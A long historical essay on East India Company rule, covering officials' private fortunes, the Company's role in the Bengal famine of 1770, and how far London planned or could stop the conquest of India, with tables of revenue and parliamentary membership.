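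Presents gave officials a personal reason to want a new nawab. Vansittart received £58,333 after the change of nawab in 1760. The Company had its own reasons for that change, since its treasury at Calcutta was empty and its unpaid troops were close to mutiny. Council members who had been left out of the presents in 1760 were jealous of those who had gained, and this sharpened their opposition to Mir Qasim. In February 1765 councillors and their associates took about £139,000 from Najm ud-Daula, only weeks after orders against large presents had arrived from London.

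### Contracts and prize money

The Company's sepoy army needed food, bullocks, boats and tents, and the officials who bought them could take a share of the money spent. Clive began his fortune as a commissary at Madras, where he earned commission on supplies. In the 1770s Governor-General Hastings appointed his private secretary, John Belli, to supply Fort William in Calcutta for a 30 per cent commission, which meant that Belli earned more when the supplies cost more.

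Soldiers also shared the treasure they captured. After the storming of Seringapatam in 1799, the army divided about £1.14 million. General George Harris took an eighth of it, £142,902, while a British private got about £7 and a sepoy about £5. Even senior officers could not count on prize money, because most campaigns captured no treasure on this scale.

### The Nawab of Arcot's creditors

At Madras, the best opportunity for the Company's employees was lending to Muhammad Ali, the Nawab of Arcot, who borrowed from them to pay the Company for its troops. The lenders charged high interest, sometimes more than 20 per cent a year, and took the right to collect taxes from particular districts as security, so the Company and its employees were competing for the same revenue. The lenders also gained if the nawab conquered more land, because he could pledge its taxes to them.

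In 1773 the Company's troops helped the Nawab of Arcot seize Tanjore, a rich rice-growing kingdom south of Madras, and he pledged much of its revenue to his creditors. The directors disapproved and ordered the Madras government to restore the raja. Lord Pigot, the governor, did so in April 1776.

Paul Benfield, a Company servant on a salary of a few hundred pounds a year, then said that he was owed £234,000. The nawab had assigned him a claim on Tanjore's revenue for £162,000 of this, and Benfield said he had lent the rest to people there. He could produce little proof. The Madras council rejected his claim but soon reversed its decision. Pigot tried to suspend his opponents on the council, and in August they had him arrested. He died in custody the following May.

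In 1784 the British government decided to pay the nawab's old debts from his revenues without examining them closely. Edmund Burke attacked the decision in Parliament in February 1785, alleging that ministers were repaying Benfield for political support. Burke had a connection with the other side. His associate William Burke was the Raja of Tanjore's agent from 1777 to 1782, a post people expected to be lucrative, according to a 1979 review of Marshall's *East Indian Fortunes*. But Edmund Burke had good reason to distrust the creditors. When commissioners examined the nawabs' later debts in the early nineteenth century, they accepted less than a tenth of claims worth over £30 million. Benfield lost his fortune in business and died poor in Paris in 1810.

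### How large were the fortunes?

Clive gained more than anyone else in 1757. The Commons inquiry put his presents at £234,000. In 1759 Mir Jafar also gave him a jagir, the right to the rent that the Company owed the nawab for its land south of Calcutta. The Company now owed this rent, about £27,000 a year, to its own employee. At that rate, the jagir would have brought in about £400,000 by his death in 1774, more than all his presents from Mir Jafar.

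Clive also used his inside knowledge to invest. In April 1765, on his way to Calcutta and before the emperor had granted the diwani, he wrote home with instructions to put all his available money, and as much as his agents could borrow, into Company stock.

William Bolts, a far less powerful employee, was worth about £90,000 after barely eight years in Bengal. Marshall estimated that British people sent home about £15 million from Bengal between 1757 and 1784. That is roughly £550,000 a year, slightly more than the Company at first spent each year from Bengal's tax revenue to buy goods for London.

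Most Company servants never made a fortune, though the minority who came home rich were very visible. By Marshall's count, 57 per cent of the civil servants appointed to Bengal between 1707 and 1775 died there. A young man who traded on borrowed money and died within a few years was likely to leave debts, although the figure doesn't show how many died poor.

### Sending the money home

A Company employee could pay the rupees he had made into its treasury in India and receive a bill, which the directors would pay in pounds in London. The directors limited these bills because they might come due before the Company had sold enough Indian goods to pay them. The Committee of Secrecy's *Eighth Report* (1773) records a limit of about £70,000 a season for one Presidency, with an exception for Clive's jagir.

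Employees with larger sums to send home bought diamonds or lent money to the Dutch, French and Danish companies, which repaid them in Europe. According to Macaulay's essay on Clive, by 1760 he had sent home more than £180,000 through the Dutch company and just over £40,000 through the East India Company. He had also bought £25,000 worth of diamonds at Madras. *Trade and Finance in the Bengal Presidency 1793-1833* describes how, by 1793, the Company had been forced to reserve a fixed part of its shipping for sending private fortunes home.

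### The nabobs

People in Britain called Company employees who came home rich "nabobs", from "nawab". Samuel Foote's comedy *The Nabob* (1772) mocked one who tries to buy his way into an old family and into Parliament. Landowners complained, partly out of snobbery towards new money, that these men drove up the price of estates and parliamentary seats. Critics also feared that men used to arbitrary power in India would corrupt British politics.

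Their money gave them influence over the Company. Each stockholder had only one vote in the General Court, but a rich man could gain more by lending his friends £500 of stock apiece. In 1763 Clive spent about £100,000 this way, enough for 200 votes, but failed to defeat the directors who were threatening his jagir.

The Commons debated Clive's conduct in May 1773. He had told its committee that he was astonished at his own moderation when he remembered the treasure open to him at Murshidabad. The House resolved that he had received £234,000 but refused to say that he had dishonoured the state. It added that he had rendered "great and meritorious services to his country", and he kept the money.

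## Did Company rule cause the Bengal famine of 1770?

Drought caused the food shortage in Bengal and Bihar. The Company made it deadlier by collecting most of the land tax as usual, restricting the grain trade and spending very little on relief. Nobody can say how many deaths this added, because estimates of the total range from about one million to ten million.

### Drought, prices and disease

Bengal had three harvests a year: a small spring crop, a rice crop around September, and the main rice crop in December, which supplied about 70 per cent of the province's rice. Poor rains in 1768 had raised prices by early 1769. That year's September crop was good enough for the Calcutta council to promise grain to Madras, but the rains stopped early and the December crop withered. The spring crop of 1770 was also thin.

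A century later, the colonial official Hunter printed many of the Company's letters from these months in *The Annals of Rural Bengal*. One official wrote that wages in Purnea, in the north, suited a time when a rupee bought 80 to 120 seers of rice (a seer was about two pounds). At Murshidabad, a rupee bought six or seven seers in June 1770 and three in July. At the July price, a labourer who earned half a rupee a month on top of his food could buy about three pounds of rice with that money.

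In Bengal, Purnea, Rajmahal, Birbhum and parts of Rajshahi suffered most. In Bihar, 50 to 60 people a day were starving to death in the streets of Patna in January, and as many as 150 a day by April. The south-eastern delta had enough rain and still had rice to sell. Spinners, weavers and silk workers were especially vulnerable because they bought their food and kept little grain at home.

Smallpox had reached Murshidabad by March 1770, and killed the young nawab. The summer rains then spread other diseases among people who had left their villages to look for food. A good harvest in September ended the worst of the hunger.

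### How many people died?

The highest estimates of the death toll began as reports about the worst districts. In May 1770 the Calcutta council wrote that over a third of the people of Purnea had died. In June Richard Becher, the Company's resident at Murshidabad, estimated that six in every sixteen people had died in the areas that had suffered most. Hunter repeated both figures as if they described the whole province.

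In November 1772, after touring part of Bengal as governor, Warren Hastings told the directors that at least one-third of the inhabitants of the whole province had died, though he had no census to work from. Hunter took a third of a population of about 30 million to get ten million deaths, which the Environment & Society Portal still gives as its upper figure. A third of Marshall's estimate of 20 million subjects in 1765 would be fewer than seven million.

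Rajat Datta, a historian of Bengal's rural economy, considers these totals inflated and puts the deaths at about 1.2 million, or 4 to 5 per cent of the population. The demographer Tim Dyson agrees that ten million is very unlikely. He thinks that on Datta's evidence even five million may be too high, but offers no figure of his own. He notes that many officials rarely left Calcutta and that the few local counts came from small, untypical places. Cultivators also moved away in bad years, so an empty village did not mean that all its residents had died.

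A local death toll supports the lower estimates. Ducarel, the Company's supervisor in Purnea, reported from attested village accounts that nearly 200,000 people had died there. Ten million deaths would be fifty times that number, and few districts were hit as hard as Purnea. Hastings's estimate that one-third of the population died may be about right for the worst areas, but the total for Bengal and Bihar was probably a few million at most.

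### The tax record

Hastings's letter of 1772 gives the net revenue collected through Murshidabad, which left out Bihar and some districts of Bengal:

| Year, from April | Net collections (rupees) | Change from 1768–69 |
|---|---|---|
| 1768–69 | 15,254,856 | |
| 1769–70, the failed harvest | 13,149,148 | −13.8% |
| 1770–71, the famine | 14,006,030 | −8.2% |
| 1771–72 | 15,333,660 | +0.5% |

The Company wrote off about 800,000 rupees for 1769–70, roughly 5 per cent of the tax due. In the spring of 1770, on the advice of its Indian deputy, Muhammad Reza Khan, it set the next year's demand at 15.2 million rupees. This was at most about 4 per cent more than the tax originally due for 1769–70. Hunter calls it a 10 per cent increase because he compares it with a figure that leaves out the tax written off. The decision was still harsh, since the Company was demanding at least a normal year's tax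 while people were starving. It collected over a million rupees less than it demanded.

Some of the tax relief only delayed payment. In January 1770 the council let the farmers of Burdwan defer up to 300,000 rupees, to be paid with the following year's rent. In Birbhum, where hundreds of villages were empty, the supervisor warned in February 1771 that he could recover arrears only by making cultivators sell their cattle and ploughs. The council suspended the claim but did not cancel it.

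Hastings explained that revenue had not fallen with the population because of "its being violently kept up to its former standard". The main method was a charge called najay, which made the surviving villagers pay the tax of neighbours who had died or fled. If 30 households owed 10 rupees each and ten of them disappeared, the remaining 20 would owe 15 each. The charge was heaviest in the villages that had lost the most people. Local collectors decided how large the loss had been, so they could also add to the charge for their own profit.

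Najay was an old custom, and Hastings said people hardly noticed it in ordinary years. He had some reason to be frank about the abuse, since it had happened before he became governor. But in the same letter he took credit for the high collections of 1771–72.

### Army grain, hoarding and relief

In October 1769 the council ordered 120,000 maunds of grain (4.8 million seers) to feed its army for six months. Two-thirds was to come from Patna and the rest from Dinajpur and Purnea, so the Company was buying in some of the hungriest parts of the country. At half a seer a day, the ration proposed for relief at Murshidabad, the grain would have fed about 53,000 people for those six months. The purchase was far too small to explain a shortage across the whole province, but it would have mattered a great deal in Patna and Purnea. In the spring the supervisor of Bihar asked the council to move a brigade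 away from Patna to save food. The council sent only two battalions and the cavalry, and only as far as Buxar, which was also short of food.

Becher and Reza Khan accused the Indian agents of English gentlemen of cornering the grain supply and forcing cultivators to sell even their seed. The council had forbidden hoarding but did not investigate. In August 1771 the directors wrote that they suspected "persons of some rank in our service" and asked why nobody had given them names, but they never got a satisfactory answer. The charge is plausible, given how Company servants had run the inland trade in salt and rice, but the surviving letters don't show how much grain these men held.

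Hunter estimated that the Company spent at most £9,000 on relief in Bengal, less than 1 per cent of what it collected through Murshidabad in the famine year. His total may leave out Patna, where relief was costing 380 rupees a day by April. The nawab and his ministers promised more for Murshidabad than the Company did. In Rangpur, where Hunter estimated that 400,000 people were starving, the supervisor handed out five rupees' worth of rice a day.

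Hunter thought that no government could have done much once the famine had begun, because Bengal had such poor transport. But the Company could evidently move grain when it needed to, since boats brought tens of thousands of maunds of rice from Bakarganj, in the delta, for its troops and dependants. Becher believed there would have been chaos without this rice, and the Company made a profit of nearly £7,000 by selling it.

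### Tax, trade and the old duty of relief

The land tax left people with less to live on when the crop failed. In February 1769, months before the main crop failed, Becher reported that the revenues "were never so closely collected before". Across Bengal and Bihar the tax came to very roughly one rupee a head. Early in the famine a rupee bought about 16 seers of rice, enough for a month at the Murshidabad ration, but by July 1770 it bought only enough for six days. Cancelling the tax in the autumn of 1769 would therefore have helped far more than cancelling it the following summer. It would also have let cultivators keep cattle and seed, though it could not have replaced the lost harvest.

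Hunter put more blame on the rules against hoarding. In his view, dealers who were free to store grain would have bought it up after the harvest and raised prices at once. People would then have eaten less, and the stock would have lasted longer. Instead, respectable merchants avoided a trade that could get them into trouble, and rice stayed fairly cheap for the first months and then ran out. Adam Smith had similarly suggested in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that the Company's restrictions on the rice trade had perhaps turned a dearth into a famine.

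This explains some of the suffering, especially where officials stopped grain from leaving one district for another. But higher prices in December would also have starved the poorest people sooner, unless someone gave them money or food. Free trade could have moved rice out of the delta, but a weaver in Purnea would still have needed money to buy it.

Indian rulers had customary ways of dealing with this problem. *Subsistence Crises in Late Eighteenth and Early Nineteenth Century Bihar* describes the historian Paul Greenough's view that people expected a king or zamindar to feed his subjects in a shortage, and that he generally did. Governments also postponed taxes and lent money for seed after a bad harvest. Local officials kept proposing such relief in 1769–70, but the council seldom agreed. An independent nawab would probably have given up more revenue, since he needed the landholders'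 loyalty and expected to keep living among them. But the old system could also be harsh. It had produced najay, and the nawab's own minister recommended the higher tax demand.

The division of power between the nawab's officers and the Company also slowed the response. The council distrusted warnings from Indian officials and treated falling revenue as the main sign of distress. On 4 February 1770, with people already dying in Patna, it told the directors that it had "not yet found any failure in the revenue". By pressing the survivors for revenue, collectors were therefore also hiding the famine from the council.

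### Why the Company did not protect its taxpayers

The economist Mancur Olson argued that a ruler who lives off taxes should treat his subjects better than a passing robber who takes everything, because the ruler will be back next year and gains by leaving people their seed and cattle.

In an invented example, a district normally pays its ruler 100 a year. If he accepts 50 after a crop failure, the district recovers and pays 100 the next year. If he forces out 90, people die or leave, and the district pays only 80 a year afterwards. Accepting 50 costs him 40 now but earns him an extra 20 in each later year, so he recovers the loss in two years and is better off from the third.

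Few of the people who made decisions for the Company could expect to be there in the third year. Many of its revenue farmers held one-year leases, and Hastings wrote that this was why they "racked" the land "without mercy". Harry Verelst, the governor, left office on 24 December 1769 without telling the directors how serious the shortage was. Smith remarked that the Company's officials wanted to leave India with their fortunes as soon as they could, and would not care if an earthquake swallowed the country the day after they left.

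The shareholders could have taken a longer view, but news took half a year to reach them and they could sell their stock at any time. They wanted a dividend every year, and the British government wanted its £400,000. The directors could not easily give up revenue in Bengal without disappointing the shareholders or the government.

Smith also saw a conflict between the Company's roles as sovereign and merchant. A sovereign should want Bengal to be rich, because a rich country pays more tax. But the Company also wanted to buy Bengal's goods cheaply and keep out other buyers, so it gained when weavers had nowhere else to sell. Smith thought its officials always put the merchant's interest first. In the famine year, however, the Company probably did more harm as a tax collector than as a buyer of cloth.

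Najay, a levy that made surviving cultivators cover the taxes of those who had died or fled, further weakened the Company's incentive to limit the famine by delaying the financial loss from depopulation. The Company had its full revenue back by 1771–72, even though fields lay empty. According to Hunter, a third of Bengal was still waste in 1789, long after the council of 1770 had gone.

### From the dividend to the Tea Act

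The shareholders expected great wealth from Bengal's taxes and raised the dividend from 6 to 10 per cent in 1766. By 1771 it was 12.5 per cent, or £400,000 a year on £3.2 million of stock. The share price peaked at about £280 in 1769 and fell that spring on news of Haidar Ali's attacks near Madras, months before the main harvest failed in Bengal.

The Company went on paying dividends while its surplus in Bengal shrank. In the figures Dutt compiled, lower revenue accounts for about 70 per cent of the fall in the surplus between 1768–69 and 1770–71, and higher civil and military spending accounts for the rest. Meanwhile, the Company's officials in Calcutta drew bills for more than £1 million on the directors, who had to pay them in London. Millions of pounds of unsold tea sat in the Company's warehouses.

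In June 1772 the London banker Alexander Fordyce fled to France after losing heavily on bets that Company stock would fall. His bank collapsed, others in London and Scotland followed, and credit dried up as far away as Amsterdam. The Bank of England refused to keep lending to the Company, which had to ask the government for help.

UCHRI's *The Total History of the Bengal Famine of 1769-70*, Monish Borah's summary of a dissertation, states that the famine led to this credit crisis. That seems too strong, since the panic began with risky banking in Britain. The famine more clearly left the Company short of money when credit failed.

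Parliament lent the Company £1.4 million in 1773 and limited its dividend to 6 per cent until it repaid the loan. The Regulating Act of the same year gave the government more say in how the Company ran Bengal. Parliament also passed the Tea Act to help the Company sell its tea. Until then the Company had auctioned its tea in London to merchants, who shipped some of it to America. Now it could ship tea there itself and reclaim the British import duties, which made legal tea cheaper. Americans still paid a tax of threepence a pound, and colonial merchants risked losing the trade.

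Borah also argues that the famine strengthened American opposition to British taxes. In November 1773 the Pennsylvania lawyer John Dickinson warned that the Company meant to do in America what it had done in Bengal. He said one and a half million people had starved there because the Company's employees had bought up the food. Three weeks later, protesters in Boston threw 342 chests of the Company's tea into the harbour.

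## Was the conquest planned, and could London have stopped it?

Nobody in London drew up a plan to conquer all of India, and for most of the period the directors said they wanted no more territory. Neither they nor the British government could easily stop a war once a governor-general had decided to fight one. But they kept most of the land the Company's armies won and often rewarded the men responsible, so the conquest was less of an accident than many British historians used to claim.

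### Letters that took six months

Since an exchange of letters with Calcutta took about a year, the directors could seldom correct a decision in time. They also had to judge their officials mainly by what the officials chose to report. *The East India Company 1784-1834* (Philips, 1940) describes the directors' complaint that Richard Wellesley, as governor-general, often sent only printed extracts from the *Calcutta Gazette*. In March 1805 the authorities in London still had no report from him of the war with Holkar, which had begun eleven months earlier, though they had learned of it by other routes.

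The Peshwa's treaty with the Company, signed at Bassein in 1802, led to war before anyone in London could have prevented it:

| Date | In India | In London |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 1802 | The Peshwa signs the treaty | |
| May 1803 | | The news arrives, and Lord Castlereagh approves |
| June 1803 | Wellesley writes that no war will follow, and a week later orders preparations for one | |
| August 1803 | War begins with Sindhia and the Raja of Nagpur | |
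| December 1803 | Both rulers make peace | Castlereagh studies the Maratha correspondence in detail for the first time |
| March 1804 | | Castlereagh sends a dispatch warning that the treaty must lead to war |

Castlereagh was president of the Board of Control, through which the government supervised the Company. The news had reached him unusually fast, in less than five months. Even if he had objected the same day, his letter would have reached India around September or October, after the fighting had begun. He later admitted to Wellesley that he had written his approval without reading the papers.

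### The directors' orders after Plassey

The directors were uneasy about their new power in Bengal from the start. In 1759, annoyed by expensive plans to fortify Calcutta, they accused their employees there of being "so thoroughly possessed with military ideas" that they had forgotten their employers were merchants.

The directors' orders on trade had little immediate effect. In 1764 they told the Company's servants in Bengal to give up the inland trade. The next year Clive set up a Society of Trade, which gave senior officials and officers a monopoly of salt, betel nut and tobacco. He thought they needed a large legal income to replace the presents they had been taking. In May 1766 the directors ordered him to close the society, but it went on trading until 1768.

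That same month the Company's directors accepted the diwani of Bengal, which Clive had taken without waiting for their approval. They condemned the "tyrannic and oppressive conduct" behind their servants' fortunes, but did not propose to give up the province.

In March 1768 the directors tried to set a limit. They told Calcutta that Bengal, Bihar and Orissa were as much as they wanted in that part of India. If the Company went further, they wrote, "we shall be led from one acquisition to another" until it could be safe only by ruling everything, and it would then probably lose the whole. They predicted the next eighty years of expansion well, but not how it would end. On the Bombay side, however, they also wanted Salsette and Bassein, which belonged to the Marathas. When the Bombay government made a treaty in 1775 to get them, Calcutta condemned it but the directors approved it. Ambitions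 in London as well as in Bombay therefore contributed to the first Maratha war.

### Wellesley and his recall

Wellesley could defy the directors partly because he also answered to the Board of Control, whose president until 1801, Henry Dundas, encouraged him. Dundas gave him much of his early inspiration, according to Philips. The directors were also pleased with him at first. After the conquest of Mysore they voted him £5,000 a year for twenty years.

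The Company's directors turned against Wellesley as his debts grew. Conquest was only part of the quarrel, because they also resented his support for private merchants, who threatened the Company's monopoly. But the law required the directors to send out orders they disliked. In December 1803 their chairman, Jacob Bosanquet, signed a dispatch confirming the treaty that had taken half of Awadh. He recorded that he was only obeying the Act of Parliament and thought the measures "fundamentally unjust". The secretary of the Board of Control later advised Castlereagh that the treaty could be defended if the way Wellesley had obtained it "could be kept out of sight".

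Castlereagh once drafted an order to return territory near Surat that the Maratha ruler of Baroda had ceded, partly because the gain looked like one more step in a deliberate policy of expansion. When he heard that the Peshwa had confirmed the transfer, he cancelled the order and congratulated Wellesley on a useful acquisition. In August 1804 he took a similar view of the treaty of Bassein, and wrote of the importance of "not disturbing upon speculative reasoning an arrangement which has been actually concluded".

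The war with Holkar ended this tolerance. Holkar defeated the British several times in 1804, and the directors pressed for Wellesley's removal. In December the prime minister, William Pitt, agreed that Wellesley had to be replaced. Cornwallis, aged 67 and in poor health, took over in July 1805 and died in October. Defeat and debt probably did more than disobedience to end Wellesley's career in India, since ministers had tolerated his disobedience while he was winning.

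The directors had meanwhile spent nine months collecting material for an enormous dispatch against Wellesley's whole record. Castlereagh let them criticise Wellesley's unconstitutional conduct but rejected the part on his wars and treaties. In May 1806 the shareholders voted 928 to 195 to commend the directors' resistance to "all schemes of conquest". James Paull, a former merchant in India, brought charges against Wellesley in the Commons, which finally cleared him in 1808.

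The recall did change policy. Sir George Barlow, who took over when Cornwallis died, returned Gwalior to Sindhia and restored much of Holkar's territory. The authorities in London also forbade new acquisitions west of the river Jumna. But the Company kept Delhi, the Carnatic and the half of Awadh that Bosanquet had thought it unjust to take.

### Napier in Sind

The conquest of Sind, on the lower Indus, is the clearest case of officials in London keeping a territory they had not wanted. The political scientist Nicholas Anderson opens *Inadvertent Expansion* (2025) with it. Late in 1842 Major General Charles Napier decided to seize the country from its rulers, the amirs. "We have no right to seize Scinde; yet we shall do so," he wrote in his journal. In February 1843 his army of about 3,000 beat one nearly four times as large at Miani, with 63 of his men killed.

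The directors condemned Napier and called for the return of Sind. The prime minister, Robert Peel, privately called the affair disgraceful. But British soldiers had died, the amirs were already defeated, and no other great power had much interest in the territory. William Gladstone, then in the cabinet, later said that "the mischief of retaining it was less than the mischief of abandoning it".

Napier had more official support than this account implies. The governor-general, Lord Ellenborough, had given him wide discretion to impose a harsher treaty on the amirs, and Ellenborough himself annexed Sind. The directors recalled Ellenborough in 1844 against the cabinet's wishes, partly because of Sind, but Napier stayed on as governor there.

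### Laws, salaries and a trial

The directors' strongest power was to recall officials from India, but before 1784 the shareholders could block a recall. In 1782 the House of Commons called for Warren Hastings's recall and the directors agreed, but the shareholders overruled them, and he stayed until 1785.

The directors also tried to remove the private rewards of conquest. Under covenants that reached Calcutta in 1765, servants had to hand over to the Company any present worth more than 4,000 rupees. This made it less profitable to install a new nawab, but officials could still profit through contracts and loans.

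Parliament's first full attempt to control the Company was the Regulating Act of 1773. It banned Company officials from accepting presents and created a governor-general at Calcutta with some authority over war and peace at Madras and Bombay. He governed with four councillors, each with an equal vote. Three of them arrived from Britain in 1774 determined to oppose Hastings, the first governor-general, and outvoted him until one of them died two years later. According to Banglapedia's *Pitt's India Act, 1784*, corruption remained as rampant as before.

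The Act also led to a new Supreme Court in Calcutta, meant to protect Indians from Europeans. *Hastings's Administration*, a chapter of a general history of India, points out that Parliament had not settled where the court's authority ended and the council's began. In 1780 the council sent sepoys to arrest the court's officers, who were trying to enforce a writ against a zamindar. Parliament reduced the court's powers the next year.

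Pitt's India Act of 1784 was more effective. It set up the Board of Control, whose six members changed with the government, as the reference page *1784 India Act* explains. The Board could amend the directors' political dispatches and send secret orders through a small committee of directors. The directors kept their patronage and the power to recall a governor-general.

In the Act, Parliament also declared that schemes of conquest in India were "repugnant to the wish, the honour, and policy of this nation". The Act's exception for Indian states that were preparing to attack was open to abuse, because the governor-general supplied the evidence of their plans. Wellesley, for example, justified taking over the Carnatic by saying that letters he had found at Tipu's capital proved the nawab's family disloyal. Nobody in London could check such a claim before he acted on it.

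Cornwallis, governor-general from 1786 to 1793, dealt with corruption by paying officials properly. A district collector received 1,500 rupees a month and a small commission on the revenue, but had to give up private trade. This seems to have made the civil service much more honest, but it did not slow the conquest. The Company made some of its largest gains in the dozen years after he left.

The impeachment of Hastings was meant to show that Parliament could punish a governor of India. The trial opened in Westminster Hall on 13 February 1788 with the queen in the audience, according to an essay by Dalrymple in DT Next, an Indian newspaper. Edmund Burke led the prosecution, which accused Hastings of extorting money from the Raja of Benares and the princesses of Awadh, taking presents and giving corrupt contracts. The Lords acquitted him in April 1795. His defence had cost him about £70,000,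 and the Company granted him a pension of £4,000 a year. The seven-year trial did not deter Wellesley, a later governor-general, who began planning his war on Mysore three years after the verdict.

### Shares and seats in Parliament

The Company could defend itself in Parliament because many members had a stake in it. Dalrymple recounts in DT Next that a parliamentary inquiry in the 1690s found the Company had used its shares to buy politicians' support. By 1783 it had enough allies to help bring down a government. Charles James Fox, then a leading minister, introduced a bill to put the Company under seven commissioners chosen by Parliament. The Company campaigned against the bill as an attack on chartered property. The bill passed the Commons, but George III let the lords know that he would regard any of them who voted for it as an enemy. The Lords rejected it, the king dismissed the ministry,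 and the Company supported Pitt in the election that followed. Pitt negotiated a milder Act with the directors.

Philips counted the members of the Commons who had served in India or belonged to the Company's commercial and shipping interests:

| Date | East India members | Share of the Commons |
|---|---|---|
| July 1784 | 60 | 11% |
| August 1802 | 95 | 14% |
| October 1806 | 103 | 16% |
| 1834 | 45 | 7% |

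Philips left out members, usually 60 to 100 of them, whose only connection to the Company was owning stock. Adding them would bring the total in 1806 to at most about 31 per cent of the House. Dalrymple's figure of around 40 per cent for shareholders alone refers to the early 1770s, and seems high compared with Philips's later counts.

These members did not form a party and seldom worked together except on Indian business. Even then they could disagree, since retired officials and London shipowners wanted different things. But ministers with small majorities had to be careful. Henry Addington, prime minister from 1801 to 1804, would not defend Wellesley for fear of losing the Company's supporters' votes. In those years the Company's influence in Parliament worked against conquest.

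Philips found that the directors' power rose and fell with their numbers in the Commons. In 1806, when those numbers peaked, the government wanted to replace Barlow with Lord Lauderdale as governor-general. The directors voted 18 to 4 against removing Barlow. Ministers had his appointment cancelled anyway but could not get Lauderdale accepted, and both sides settled on Lord Minto.

### An unplanned empire?

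Many British historians once described the conquest as an accident. J. R. Seeley wrote in *The Expansion of England* (1883) that the English had never done anything great "so unintentionally, so accidentally" as the conquest of India. Muir (1915), in *The Making of British India 1756-1858*, agreed that the Company's traders had never planned or wanted an empire. He thought most governors went out determined to avoid conquest but found they could not. Muir also believed that British rule had given India unity, peace and impartial law, and seeing the conquest as unplanned makes it easier to admire the empire.

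The historian John Galbraith better explained how expansion could happen without a plan. In a 1960 article on the "turbulent frontier", he argued that colonial governors annexed disorderly neighbours to protect the land they already held, which gave them a new frontier with new disorderly neighbours. The Company's last war with the Marathas began in much this way. In 1816 the authorities in London approved action against the Pindaris, mounted raiders from central India who had plundered Company territory. The governor-general, Lord Hastings, turned this into a campaign that ended with the removal of the Peshwa.

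But disorder on a frontier was not always a good reason to advance. The officials who reported it were often the ones who wanted to annex the territory. The Company also caused some of the disorder, because when it defeated a state, that state's soldiers lost their employer and might take up raiding.

Anderson treats unauthorised conquest as a principal-agent problem with two steps. First, people far from the capital seize territory because their leaders cannot watch them. Then the leaders must decide whether to keep it. They tend to do so unless it risks a serious conflict with another power, because the work of taking the territory is already done, the public may admire the conquerors, and withdrawal looks humiliating.

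Anderson's *Push and Pull on the Periphery* found that nearly one in four of 258 territorial gains by great powers between 1816 and 2014 were unauthorised in this sense. Unauthorised gains made up a larger share where the territory had no telegraph connection and where the risk was low, even after allowing for the date and the distance from the capital.

Anderson compares two French conquests in Tonkin, in northern Vietnam, to show how the risk of a foreign reaction affects whether a government keeps territory seized without its permission. When a French officer, François Garnier, seized Tonkin in 1873, the French government gave it back because it worried about how Germany and Britain would react. When Henri Rivière did the same in 1882–83, ministers in Paris thought the danger was small and kept it. Anderson notes that they were wrong, as the decision led to a war with China. After the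 French defeat in India in 1761, the Company's superiors seldom had to fear that another European power would make them return a conquest.

Anderson's theory fits Sind very well, but his figures are less useful for understanding the Company as a whole because they begin in 1816, when the Company already held Bengal and Delhi and had defeated Mysore. He also asks whether leaders in the capital authorised a conquest. That is hard to answer for Wellesley's conquests, because Dundas encouraged him, the directors opposed him and Castlereagh kept changing his mind.

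### The case for design

The Company's leaders had tried to win territory by force long before Clive. In 1686 Sir Josiah Child, the Company's governor in London, sent warships and soldiers to fight the Mughals, with the approval of James II. Mughal officials in Bengal had been demanding customs duties that the Company thought it did not owe. Child wanted a fortified base there and planned to capture the port of Chittagong.

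The war went badly for the Company. It had to abandon its factory at Hugli and failed in an attempt on Chittagong. On the west coast it seized Mughal ships, and in 1689 Emperor Aurangzeb's naval commander landed at Bombay and besieged the Company's men in the fort. The following year the Company begged the emperor's pardon and paid a fine of 150,000 rupees.

In 1687, during Child's War, the directors wrote to their officials telling them to build up enough military power and revenue to support "a large, well-grounded, sure English dominion in India for all time to come". They probably meant fortified ports with their own taxes, which the Company already had at Madras and Bombay, rather than an empire. Even so, the letter is hard to reconcile with the claim in *The Directors of the East India Company, 1754-1790* (Parker, 1977) that the directors had steadfastly resisted territorial acquisition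 for the century and a half before 1754. It would be more accurate to say that they became cautious after losing the war.

The historian James Vaughn makes a stronger case for planning in the 1760s. In *The Politics of Empire at the Accession of George III* (2019), he argues that the empire in Bengal grew out of political conflict in Britain as well as events in India. Laurence Sulivan, the leading director, wanted the Company to stay focused on trade. In 1764, after news of the war with Mir Qasim frightened the shareholders, Clive refused to return to Bengal while Sulivan controlled the Company. Clive's allies won that year's election, and a year later he took the diwani. The shareholders had not voted for that grant, but they had chosen a man well known for overthrowing a nawab.

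Conquest then changed who ran the Company. Before 1754, Parker finds, the directors all came from London's merchants and financiers. In the following decades, men who had made their careers in India joined them. These new directors were often loyal to factions formed there, and few can have thought the Company should never have governed Bengal.

### Which explanation fits which decade?

Marshall places the conquest between accident and design. He attributes most of the initiative to the British in India, who had troops and private fortunes to make or protect. They could see the advantage of a friendlier nawab without planning an empire. People in Britain had not told them to take Bengal, but soon wanted a share of its revenue.

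Dates are the best evidence for choosing between these views. If London planned a conquest, its orders should come first, as they did in 1686. If officials in India acted alone, approval should come afterwards or not at all. It also matters whether those officials were punished and the land returned. Private profit is easier to test as a motive because Cornwallis's civil service reforms changed the rules. If it was the main motive, conquest should have slowed after those reforms.

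| Period | Main events | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1686–90 | Child's war | Design in London, which failed |
| 1746–65 | Wars with the French, Plassey and the diwani | Initiative and private interests in India, with government help against France |
| 1765–84 | The Company keeps Bengal and fights for Salsette | London keeps the revenue and wants limited additions |
| 1784–98 | Few gains except from Mysore in 1792 | Restraint from London mostly works |
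| 1798–1805 | Wellesley's wars | Design by a governor-general, with some support from ministers |
| 1805–13 | Few gains within India | Restraint works again |
| 1813–23 | Wars with Nepal and the Marathas | Frontier disorder and an ambitious governor-general |
| 1843–49 | Sind and the Punjab | Officials in India act first and London accepts |
| 1848–56 | Lapsed states and Awadh | A policy made in Calcutta and mostly approved in London |

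Private profit explains the conquests of the 1750s and 1760s much better than it explains Wellesley's. He turned down £100,000 from the treasure of Seringapatam, and his aims were to shut out the French and make the Company the supreme power in India. A desire for patronage does not explain the directors' behaviour after 1798 either, because they increasingly opposed wars that gave them many more jobs to give away. By Philips's figures, they appointed an average of 134 military cadets a year from 1793 to 1797 and 338 a year from 1798 to 1805.

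Slow mail made it easier for officials in India to conquer without permission, but the conquest continued after communication improved. By the 1850s steamships and the overland route through Egypt had cut the journey to about six weeks. Dalhousie asked for permission before he annexed Awadh, and the directors' authorization, sent in November 1855, reached him in early January. The directors had already blocked the annexation of Karauli, so they could have refused this one too.

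Earlier directors and ministers could not have prevented Plassey or the war of 1803. They could have returned more territory, as Barlow did in 1805, or stopped giving pensions and titles to successful conquerors. Returning territory would have meant giving up revenue the Company needed to pay its debts, and sometimes restoring rulers who had good reason to want revenge. Restraint from London kept the peace for years at a time, but Philips thinks even this strengthened the Company's hold on India by giving it time to organise what it had taken.

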